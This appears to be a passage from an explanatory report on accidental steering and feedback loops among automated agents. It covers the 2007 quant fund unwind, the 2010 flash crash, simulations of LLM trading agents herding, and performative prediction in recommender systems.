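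Friday's rebound did little for funds that had already sold. Based on the figures in the table, a fund that began Tuesday with $100 at 8:1 leverage and kept its positions the same size all week would have finished Friday with about $96. The same fund would have finished with about $90 if it had halved its positions on Wednesday night, and about $73 if it had sold everything on Thursday night. The following week, the financial press reported that some of the best-known funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

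### Thin profits and more borrowing

The test strategy's returns had been falling for years. Before trading costs, it earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Nobody could have earned the 1995 figure, since it required trading almost 4,800 different stocks every day. Khandani and Lo attributed the decline to more competition, better trading technology and calmer markets. Meanwhile, money kept coming into funds of this kind, and at the start of 2007 the hedge funds in the two most relevant categories of one large database managed over $160 billion.

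When a fund's strategy earns less per dollar, the fund can keep up its investors' returns by using leverage to hold larger positions. To match the return it earned in 1998 with 2:1 leverage, the test strategy needed leverage of about 4:1 in 2005 and almost 9:1 in 2007. The funds kept their real leverage secret, so these figures are only calculations of what they would have needed.

The risk models made the borrowing look safe. The standard deviation of the strategy's daily returns fell from 1.68% in 2000, when the whole market was turbulent, to 0.46% in 2005. The funds themselves may have caused some of this decline, because buying what others are dumping and selling what others are chasing evens out prices. Khandani and Lo point out that the lower volatility was then used to justify more leverage. As more money followed these strategies, they looked safer, and the funds had more to sell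 if anything went wrong.

### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo propose that somebody unwound at least one very large market-neutral portfolio on 7 and 8 August, selling its long positions and buying back its short ones. The selling lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and the buying raised the prices of shares they had bet against, so those funds lost money on both. Many then cut their own positions before Thursday's opening, either because they were alarmed or because their lenders' limits forced them to. Khandani and Lo call these cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", since they caused much of Thursday's loss.

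Several things fit this account. No market news explains the losses on Tuesday and Wednesday. Share indexes rose on those days, so the seller was probably not an ordinary fund that mainly owned shares. The strategy lost most among medium-sized companies, where funds using similar strategies would be expected to trade, because the smallest companies' shares are hard to trade in bulk and the largest offer little profit. Friday's rebound also suggests that the pressure on prices was temporary. If the patterns the funds relied on had stopped working, prices would presumably have stayed where they were.

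Khandani and Lo illustrate the mechanism with a deliberately silly strategy, which buys every share with an odd identification number and shorts every share with an even one. If several large funds use the same strategy, good or bad, and one of them quickly closes its positions, the others lose money.

The researchers couldn't tell who sold first or why. A firm with losses on subprime mortgages, the risky American home loans that were going bad that summer, may have raised cash by selling whatever was easiest to sell. Or several managers may have separately reduced their leverage as a precaution, without realizing how many others held the same shares. The second explanation is a clearer example of accidental steering, because even the first sellers would have been trying to be careful.

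In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades and found signs that the unwinding had begun in July, with two sharper bursts in August. One ran from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and the other from the opening on Monday 6 August until 1 p.m., before the test strategy had lost anything. They also concluded that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, pulled back from 8 August. A simulated market-making strategy that was profitable before and after that week lost money during it. Wednesday and Thursday may therefore have been so bad partly because there were fewer buyers, not just more sellers.

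Trading volume supports the idea that funds with similar methods were behind the selling. Khandani and Lo scored each share on five factors that quantitative funds commonly use, then measured how much of the variation in trading across shares those scores explained. The scores explained more than 10% in early August, but had always explained less than 5% before July.

All of this evidence is indirect, because it comes from simulated strategies and market data, and no fund has released its records. In their first paper, Khandani and Lo assumed that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. In their second, they suspected that even the people at the centre of it knew only part of what had happened. That is close to Manheim's condition that at least one party fails to anticipate what the group is doing.

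### What the risk models left out

Suppose a single fund holds a portfolio, and selling all of it quickly would move prices against the fund by 0.5%. At 8:1 leverage, that would cost the fund 2% of its capital. Now suppose 20 funds of the same size hold the same portfolio, and the effects of their sales simply add up. If they all sell, prices move by 10% and each fund loses 40% of its capital. Until they sell, each fund may have the same history of returns as the single fund. A risk model based on that history would produce the same estimate in both situations, but the estimate would be right only for the single fund.

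The range over which a fund's risk estimate was valid therefore depended on how many others held the same positions, a number no fund could look up. Rothman, an analyst quoted by Khandani and Lo, wrote soon afterwards that the models had not accounted for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

The funds held similar positions partly because they searched the same historical data and tended to find the same patterns. Many also used risk software from the same few companies, which gave them exposure to the same factors. Together the funds formed a monoculture, even though each was well diversified by its own measures.

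Better information would have removed only part of the danger. Khandani and Lo expected another forced sale to do less damage in the near future, because funds now had some idea of how crowded the strategy was. The harm that came from not knowing this was accidental steering. But they also argued that an agreement among funds to borrow less would not hold, because each fund would gain by borrowing more while the others borrowed less, which is a social dilemma.

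### Why adding funds does not help

Having many funds in a market could make it safer, since one fund may buy what another sells. This effect weakens as the funds' trades become more correlated.

Let each fund's net trade on a given day have variance s², and let every pair of funds have correlation r. Each pair then has covariance r × s². With N funds, the variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

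N × s² + N(N − 1) × r × s²

To get the variance of the average trade, divide by N²:

s² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

As the number of funds, N, grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first doesn't change, so the variance can't fall below r × s².

| Number of funds | Variance of average trade, r = 0 | Variance of average trade, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 s² | 1.000 s² |
| 10 | 0.100 s² | 0.370 s² |
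| 100 | 0.010 s² | 0.307 s² |
| 1,000 | 0.001 s² | 0.301 s² |

With 100 funds, a correlation of 0.3 between each pair's trades makes the variance of the average trade about 31 times what it would be if the funds traded independently. The standard deviation is 0.55s instead of 0.1s, where s is the standard deviation of a single fund's trade. The 100 funds' trades cancel out only about as much as those of 3.3 independent funds would, and adding another 900 funds hardly changes that.

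The formula treats r as fixed, which can understate the risk. In a quiet week, funds trade at different times and for different reasons. When they all hit their loss limits together, r moves towards 1, and at r = 1 the average has variance s² however many funds there are. An estimate of r from quiet weeks would therefore have been too low for the week when the funds sold together.

### AI agents that manage savings

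Investors can now ask an AI agent for advice and have it carry out the trades, and a few companies supply most of the underlying models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates what might happen if such agents managed a noticeable share of the stock market. Each client's agent forms a view of 20 large American companies, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk daily and trades. The simulated share prices are based on real returns between 1990 and 2022, rearranged in blocks, and the agents' trades then push prices up or down. Agents also review their portfolios more often after big market moves, because clients open the app then.

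Half of the agents follow a volatility rule, which reduces the client's shareholdings when prices start to swing more than the client's target allows. Three in ten follow a loss rule, which halves the client's shareholdings after a fall of 15% from their peak. Both rules are meant to protect the client.

Kohli set the similarity of the agents' views from published figures where there were any. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which gives two random clients a 66% chance of using the same provider. Earlier research suggested that about 48% of the variation in a model's views is common to all providers, and Kohli assumed that 40% of each agent's view is specific to its client. The correlation between two agents' views is then

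0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

By the formula above, agents with that correlation are equivalent to about two independent investors, however many agents there are. Dividing the clients evenly among a great many providers would raise the equivalent number only to about 3.5.

In the simulation, the whole market fell when the safety rules made agents cut their total shareholdings at the same time. Their shared views were not the main cause. Agents with similar opinions mostly agreed about which shares to prefer, so they moved money between companies and crowded into the same ones. Kohli measured the damage by how far the agents' trades pushed the share index down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. This was roughly one and a half to two times as large as with an older kind of automated adviser that held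 identical views but reviewed its clients once a month, on staggered dates. Making the agents' views more alike did not increase the fall.

That result depends on what the agents agree about. When Kohli fed all of them the same false bad news for five days, the index fell by about 1.2%. When only one provider's agents received the false news, the index fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%. Having several providers is a good defence against an error in one of them, though it did not help with the safety rules.

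As in 2007, the danger did not show up in the usual measure of risk. The index's yearly volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market.

Kohli then tested ways to reduce the extreme selling, with agents holding 5% of the market. Dividing the clients among ten equal providers made no detectable difference. Giving agents different settings for their safety rules, so that they didn't all reach their limits together, cut extreme selling by 52%. Spreading each trade over five days cut it by 24%, and capping the agents' combined trading during heavy one-way flows cut it by 35%. The last three measures together cut it by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients, and by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents holding 10% of the market deepened a fall of 39.7% by 8.6 percentage points. With the measures in place, they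 deepened it by about 2.5 points, though that figure is very uncertain.

The reduction of about two-thirds applies to market-wide falls, and August 2007 wasn't one. The index rose on the first two days, while the shares that the funds owned fell relative to the ones they had shorted. Kohli measured that kind of disruption separately, by removing the index's movement from each share's. The same three measures reduced it by only 24%, so they would be less effective against a repeat of 2007 than against a market-wide fall.

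The simulation also leaves out traders who might anticipate the agents' selling and could either soften it by buying or profit by selling first. The agents are fixed rules calibrated to resemble language models, so the simulation can't show whether real models would behave this way.

### How far AI agents trade today

The 5% share is hypothetical because large-scale data on trading by such agents do not yet exist. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. The survey gives little indication of how many let an agent trade for them.

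Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in June 2026 that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (*Agents of change*, Breeden 2026). She said this could change quickly, and that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She also raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a collapse.

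A parliamentary committee had already accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which the Bank disputed in a letter that lawmakers published in April. Breeden wrote that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could make a selloff worse, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). None of these warnings describes a case of AI agents herding in a real market.

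The Bank is running its herding simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a plan to have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and to compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The comparison could show whether language models given similar information make more similar trades than the fixed-rule managers do, and which conditions strengthen or weaken the effect.

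## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered most of that within half an hour. No news explained the drop. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost nearly 1,000 points before ending the day down 348. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together. MarketWatch (2010), in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, printed an edited summary of their report, which gives a central role to a program that set its selling speed according to trading volume.

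### A program that sold by volume

The program was selling for a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, that wanted to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The company planned to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, worth $50 times the index. If share prices fell, the company's gain on the contracts would offset part of the loss on its shares.

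Anyone selling that much wants to avoid pushing the price down, so they need to know how liquid the market is, meaning how much it can absorb near the current price. Liquidity is hard to observe because many buyers don't post an order until they see a price they like. Volume, the number of contracts traded, is easy to observe and normally a fair proxy. Heavy volume usually means plenty of people are buying, so a seller who supplies a small, fixed share of it won't move the price much. If buyers leave, volume usually falls and the seller automatically slows down.

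The company set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". For an earlier sale of similar size, it had combined manual trading with programs that also took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell on that occasion, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

### The fall and the five-second halt

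Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

| Time (p.m., Eastern) | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within seconds, are probably among the first buyers, and build up about 3,300 contracts. |
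| 2:41 to 2:44 | The fast traders sell about 2,000 of those contracts. The price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls by another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 buy orders remain, worth about $58 million. The exchange halts trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
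| About 2:51 | The program finishes. |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the drop. |

As the price fell, volume no longer indicated liquidity. Hammond and colleagues put volume at almost eight times its level at the same time the day before, while waiting buy orders fell to less than 1% of their morning level. The regulators called the rapid trading among the fast traders a "hot-potato" effect. This trading raised volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts, and the program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

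The halt was automatic. Such a halt starts when waiting orders would push the E-mini price more than six index points beyond a reference level. For five seconds, traders can place, change or cancel orders but cannot trade. The market then reopens with an auction. On 6 May, the pause gave buyers time to return without more sales pushing the price down.

### How reselling speeds up the program

Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for reasons unrelated to the program. In its first minute, the program sells 9% of that, or 900. If each contract goes straight to someone who keeps it, volume rises to 10,900, so the program sells 981 in the next minute and soon settles at 989 a minute.

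Now suppose fast traders pass each contract around, so that it changes hands ten times before someone keeps it. The first 900 contracts produce 9,000 trades and total volume is 19,000. The program then sells 1,710, which raises volume to 27,100, and sells 2,439 in the third minute. If each contract changes hands k times, the rule is

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (10,000 + k × this minute's sales)

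| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Sales in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 5 | Minute 10 | Minutes to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 989 | 989 | 76 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,606 | 1,636 | 47 |
| 10 | 900 | 1,710 | 3,686 | 5,862 | 16 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 5,280 | 13,038 | 11 |

Each row has the same number of people who want to keep the contracts. Sales level off if k is below about 11.1 (1/0.09). Above that, they grow until the program runs out of contracts, much as the Amazon book prices climbed once the sellers' two factors multiplied to more than 1.

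The top row shows why the program might have seemed safe to its owner. Its own sales raise the volume it measures by only about a tenth. The rate multiplies only if other traders resell what the program has sold, and they can do so without knowing it exists.

The example leaves out prices and assumes that k is constant, and nobody has measured k for 6 May. In the last 15 seconds before the halt, fast traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings, but many of those contracts would not have come from the program.

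### How much the program mattered

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected to the emphasis on this one seller. It pointed out that the program accounted for 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The seller's orders were small, other traders didn't know their combined size, and more than half of them went through while prices were rising.

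CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but the last point is correct and hard to reconcile with a simple version of the official account. By the regulators' figures, the program sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt, at roughly 2,600 a minute, and about 40,000 afterwards, at roughly 7,000 a minute. It was therefore selling fastest during the recovery, when buyers had returned and could absorb the contracts. Fast selling pushed the price down only when there were too few buyers, and the program could not detect that from volume.

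The 5% figure is less persuasive. When volume is rising quickly, 9% of the previous minute's volume is a smaller share of the current minute's, or 4.5% if volume doubles. The figure also counts every resale by a fast trader as a sale. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings for the day sold just over 80,000 contracts more than they bought. The program accounted for 35,000 of these, more than two-fifths. Investors on the other side took about 50,000, so without the program they could have bought all the rest, provided they were still willing to buy at higher prices.

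### Fast traders behaving as usual

In *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined what the fast traders did. Using confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, they sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading volume and position size. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day but held only small positions, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

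Together, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale. They tended to buy in the same seconds that the price rose and sell when it fell, and they continued to do so during the crash. The market makers normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found evidence that the fast traders were taking other people's orders just before prices moved. From 3 to 5 May, they made about 34% of all purchases that accepted a seller's posted price, but about 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before that price rose. The pattern was similar when prices fell, and on 6 May.

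In a 2011 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but that their response had made it worse. The published version focuses on the finding that their behaviour did not change. The two conclusions are compatible because a trader who never holds much and sells quickly can be harmless when there are many buyers but make things worse when there are few. The fast traders kept their own metric, a small holding, under control throughout, but the mutual fund company's metric failed.

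The company itself probably lost money in the crash, as Manheim's definition of accidental steering requires. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, conclude that a crash like this can be extremely costly for a large seller who relies on one market. They also offer another explanation for the lack of buyers. Arbitrageurs normally buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one, which brings in buyers from elsewhere. Menkveld and Yueshen found what they call suggestive evidence that this link had broken down, leaving the program dependent on buyers in the E-mini market.

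### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked alone and had been placing E-mini orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Large sell orders make other traders think many people want to sell, and if they lower their prices in response, the spoofer can buy cheaply.

Sarao admitted the conduct in a settlement, the *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2016). His program kept several large sell orders a few steps above the best available price and moved them whenever the market moved, so hardly any traded. On 6 May, it ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Eastern time. Its orders totaled $170 million to more than $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders. He cancelled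 them about a minute before the steepest fall began, but kept placing other spoof orders until 2:45.

The settlement states that Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. It does not state that he caused the crash, and no trial tested whether he did. The regulators' 2010 report doesn't answer that question either. James Moser, who oversaw the CFTC's work on it, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that investigators had all the orders but had not looked for spoofing.

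Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined the orders to the millisecond. They confirmed that sell orders far from the current price had piled up in the hour before the crash, as Sarao's would have. But they found that such orders had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that his orders probably weren't necessary for the crash, and that the nervous market and the mutual fund company's sale were enough to explain it. They couldn't rule out that some trading programs had reacted to his orders and helped drive buyers away.

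The settlement's figures suggest a small effect on a typical day. While Sarao's main program was running, the price fell by a little more than one tick on average. A tick was about 0.025% of the price, and the fall on 6 May was about 200 times as large. One legal commentary, FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, argues that Sarao ran the program so often that it can't explain one exceptional day. But the same reasoning would rule out the fast traders, who were also behaving as usual, and the same behaviour can do more damage when the market is already short of buyers.

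The court ordered Sarao to pay about $38.6 million. He also pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* that he had already spent four months in jail, and that prosecutors asked the judge not to give him more jail time because he had helped them find other cheats.

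Sarao's orders are an example of what Manheim calls input spoofing, which is planting false evidence for someone else's model to use. This makes 6 May a mixed case, because one party was exploiting the others. But Sarao was trying to profit from small price movements, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that nobody, including him, could have foreseen a crash. The largest measurable contributions to the crash came from parties who were not trying to mislead anyone.

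### Trading halts and price bands

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Trading firms had set their systems to pause after sudden price changes, and many now paused together. Some firms worried that the prices were errors, and others that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Each pause protected the firm that paused, but sell orders kept arriving and there were fewer firms to buy. For some orders, the only quotes left were placeholders that nobody expected to use, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the earlier price.

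A trading halt has to cover every exchange to stop all the sellers. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several falling shares that afternoon, but CME Group reported that orders then went to other venues and the shares kept falling. In June 2010, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share on all American exchanges for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

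Price bands replaced that rule from 2013. They block trades at prices too far from a share's average over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% for most large companies during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses. A separate rule halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% from the previous day's close. The fall on 6 May would have been large enough to trigger this halt, but it did not trigger the market-wide halts that existed then.

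The record since then is mixed. On 24 August 2015, when prices plunged at the opening, the bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses. Many were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and pauses in some securities made it harder for traders to price others. Market-wide halts occurred on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on three of them the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. A halt gives absent buyers time to return, but the pandemic gave many buyers good reason to stay away. Smaller shocks don't reach the market-wide limit. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes.

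### AI traders in simulated crashes

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested how traders run by language models might affect such a shock. Without these traders, the simulated market absorbed a large sell program with a fall of 2.6%. Agents using a DeepSeek model sold once their holdings showed a loss. With 200 of them in the market, the same program caused a flash crash in 32% of runs, and with 300 it did so in 94%. Agents using Google's Gemini bought some of the falling shares, but with 800 of these agents in the market, a crash still occurred in 92% of runs.

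Unlike in 2010, these agents reacted to falling prices rather than to volume, which is closer to the loss rules in Kohli's simulation of savings agents. When the experimenters fed agents the false White House report, 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents crashed the market in every run, but agents using a third model, Luna, held on to their shares and the report had no effect. Hard limits, combined with a safeguard that the paper calls a fast path, stopped both the crashes that agents caused and those they deepened.

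These experiments used language models, so they provide little evidence about traders that learn by trial and error. There is some theoretical reason to worry about those traders too. Hammond and colleagues point out that under modest conditions, Q-learning, the method used in the pricing experiments, reliably settles on a good strategy when one program learns alone. When several programs with partly conflicting aims learn together, they may cycle without ever settling. This is a reason to test them together, but it doesn't show that they would cause a crash.

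## Recommender systems, their users and content creators

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products each user of a platform sees, and in what order. Many rank items by predicting what the user will do next, such as click, comment or keep watching, and the platform regularly updates the predictions using what users did. The rankings therefore help produce the behaviour that the system later learns from. This can create a slower version of the feedback that affected the selling program of 2010, which sped up because the reselling of its own contracts raised the trading volume it measured.

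### What each party optimizes

The ranking model raises predicted engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying, retweeting and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). The platform uses engagement as a stand-in for a broader goal of getting people to value the service and keep coming back.

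Users pick whatever seems worth a click now, which may not be what they would choose on reflection. Creators, including video makers, news publishers and politicians, want reach (the number of people who see their work) as a proxy for income, influence or votes. Rival platforms raise their own engagement and compete for the same users' time and the same creators' work.

Nobody has to cheat for this arrangement to go wrong. (Fake accounts and planned manipulation do occur, but they involve an opponent.) Suppose a platform shows posts in time order and then introduces ranking:

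1. The platform trains a model on past clicks, which show that angry posts get slightly more clicks than calm ones.
2. It ranks angry posts a little higher, so more people see them and click on them.
3. Creators notice which of their posts did well. Some write more angry posts, and get better at it.
4. Users start to follow accounts that the feed has shown them. They may also develop a taste for angry posts, or tire of them.
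5. The platform retrains the model on the new clicks, which reflect users' original tastes, the earlier ranking and the creators' response all at once.

The platform can't tell from clicks alone how much each of these contributed. It can learn something by occasionally ranking posts at random, much as the sellers in the pricing example could by varying their prices. But random ranking for a few users doesn't remove the effect of the creators' response, because the creators have already changed what they post.

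### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave such loops a general mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that appears once the platform uses that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D stays the same whatever the model, but here it depends on θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. Retraining finds the model that would have done best on the data produced under the previous one:

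next θ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by how much probability has to shift, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
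- The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
- The strong convexity, γ, is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. When it is high, a small change in the data can't move the best model far.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, the distance shrinks every time, so retraining converges on a single stable point wherever it starts. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that when ε is γ/β or more, in some cases retraining never converges.

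For a one-variable version, let θ be the number of extra clicks per 1,000 views that the model predicts for an angry post compared with a calm one. With no ranking, the true number is 10. Each extra click that the model predicts moves angry posts up the feed and encourages creators to work harder on them, which raises the true number by s. If the loss is squared error, the retrained model predicts the average from the previous round:

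next θ = 10 + s × current θ

For squared error, β and γ are equal, so retraining is sure to settle if s is below 1. Starting from a model that predicts no difference, s = 0.4 gives predictions of 10, 14, 15.6 and 16.2, and they settle at 16.7. With s = 1.2, they go 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing until something outside the equation stops them. (A post can't get more than 1,000 clicks from 1,000 views if each viewer clicks once.)

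Even in the loop that settles, angry posts get two-thirds more extra clicks than they would without ranking. The platform has no obvious reason to worry, because the model predicts 16.7 and the posts get 16.7. Similarly, the sellers charging 35 had no obvious reason to worry when their sales forecasts came true.

A loop can also swing back and forth. If users tire of angry posts so quickly that s is −1.2, the predictions go 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9, and the swings widen. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining on earlier snapshots of the data as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. In the example, training on the last two rounds makes the swings die out. At s = 1.2, it only slows the long-run growth, from 20% a round to about 13%.

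### A settled model is not always a good one

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest average loss on the data it produces. They use a biased coin as an example, but clicks work equally well. Suppose a user would click on 70% of cookery videos and 30% of sports videos if predictions had no effect. For every 10 percentage points that a prediction is above or below 50%, the actual click rate rises or falls by 2 points.

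Retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, which exactly match the actual rates. But the model with the smallest average squared error predicts about 83% and 17%, while the actual rates under its influence are about 77% and 23%. It overstates both preferences, yet its error is 0.183 instead of 0.188 because lopsided tastes are easier to predict. A platform that fully accounted for its influence on users and optimized only for accuracy would therefore push them further than one that naively retrained.

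The two kinds of model are close together when sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved, but closeness doesn't guarantee a low loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining reliably converges on the model whose loss on its own data is higher than any other model's. The sensitivity in that case is between half of γ/β and γ/β, so the guarantee of convergence still holds.

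### Several platforms learning at once

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to several learners, each with data that depend on all of their models. In one example, several mapping apps forecast travel times on the same roads. Drivers choose routes based on the forecasts, so the actual times depend on all the apps.

When each learner's loss depends only on its own model and data, and they all retrain at the same time, the process is sure to settle if

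(ε₁β₁/γ₁)² + (ε₂β₂/γ₂)² + … + (εₙβₙ/γₙ)² < 1

Here ε₁ is the sensitivity of the first learner's data to changes in all the models, not just its own. With one learner, the condition is the same as before. Each additional learner adds a term to the sum and may also make the others' data more sensitive.

Suppose creators post the same material on several platforms. Each extra click that any platform predicts for angry posts raises the true number on all of them by 0.4. If n platforms start out alike and retrain together, each one's prediction follows

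next θ = 10 + 0.4 × n × current θ

| Platforms | 1st retraining | 2nd | 5th | 10th | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 33.6 | 44.6 | 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 22 | 74.4 | 259.6 | Never |

The loop runs away only when all three platforms retrain. If one platform tested its own loop while the other two left their models unchanged, it would see the loop settle. As in Manheim's threshold model, a newcomer can push the existing parties out of the range in which their methods are valid, even if none of them changes those methods.

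The example probably exaggerates the danger, because it assumes that each new platform adds its full influence on creators. A platform that only took users from the others would weaken their influence as it gained its own. The figure of 0.4 is also invented. Narang and colleagues ran their experiments on synthetic data and a simulation built from ride-sharing data, not on social media. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) mentions platforms competing for attention as an application and extends its stability results to several learners, but that extension is also theoretical.

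### Simulations of the feedback loop

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Each user chose one item per step, influenced by taste and the order of the recommendations, and ten new items arrived at every step. The researchers compared four common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with ideal recommendations based on the users' true tastes. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen.

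When the systems trained only once, users with similar profiles became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the effect soon faded. When the systems retrained at every step, all four methods made users more alike than they needed to be, and the effect kept growing without making the recommendations more useful. The users who got the least value from the system tended to be those whose choices had become too similar to someone else's. Users' tastes were fixed, so the feedback loop in the data was enough to cause this. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a variant of retraining that aims to reach a stable point while protecting underrepresented groups.

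*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated a user whose tastes change. Each system chose from 100 items and showed the user five at a time for 5,000 steps. The user's interest in an item changed slightly each time they clicked on it or ignored it. Every system except the random one quickly narrowed to the same five items. A system that knew the user's current interests perfectly narrowed faster than two that had to learn them, so better predictions made the problem worse. The best remedies were to keep adding new items and recommending some items at random.

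This simulation is weaker evidence that real tastes narrow, because Jiang and colleagues chose a rule under which interest in any item eventually becomes extreme if the user sees it often enough. In an appendix, they apply the one-variable equation above to a user's interest in a single item, and under that equation interest can either settle or grow ever more extreme. Finding out which happens in real people would take data.

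### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. Metz reported for CNN Business, based on internal documents, that the company quickly devised a new metric called "meaningful social interactions". It scored likes, comments and other responses differently, and took into account the relationship between the people involved. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said the aim was to make the feed more about connecting with people and "less about consuming media in isolation" (Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*).

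Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook's changes reduced the time people spent on the site by roughly 5%. The company was replacing one proxy metric, time spent, with another that it presented as closer to its goal.

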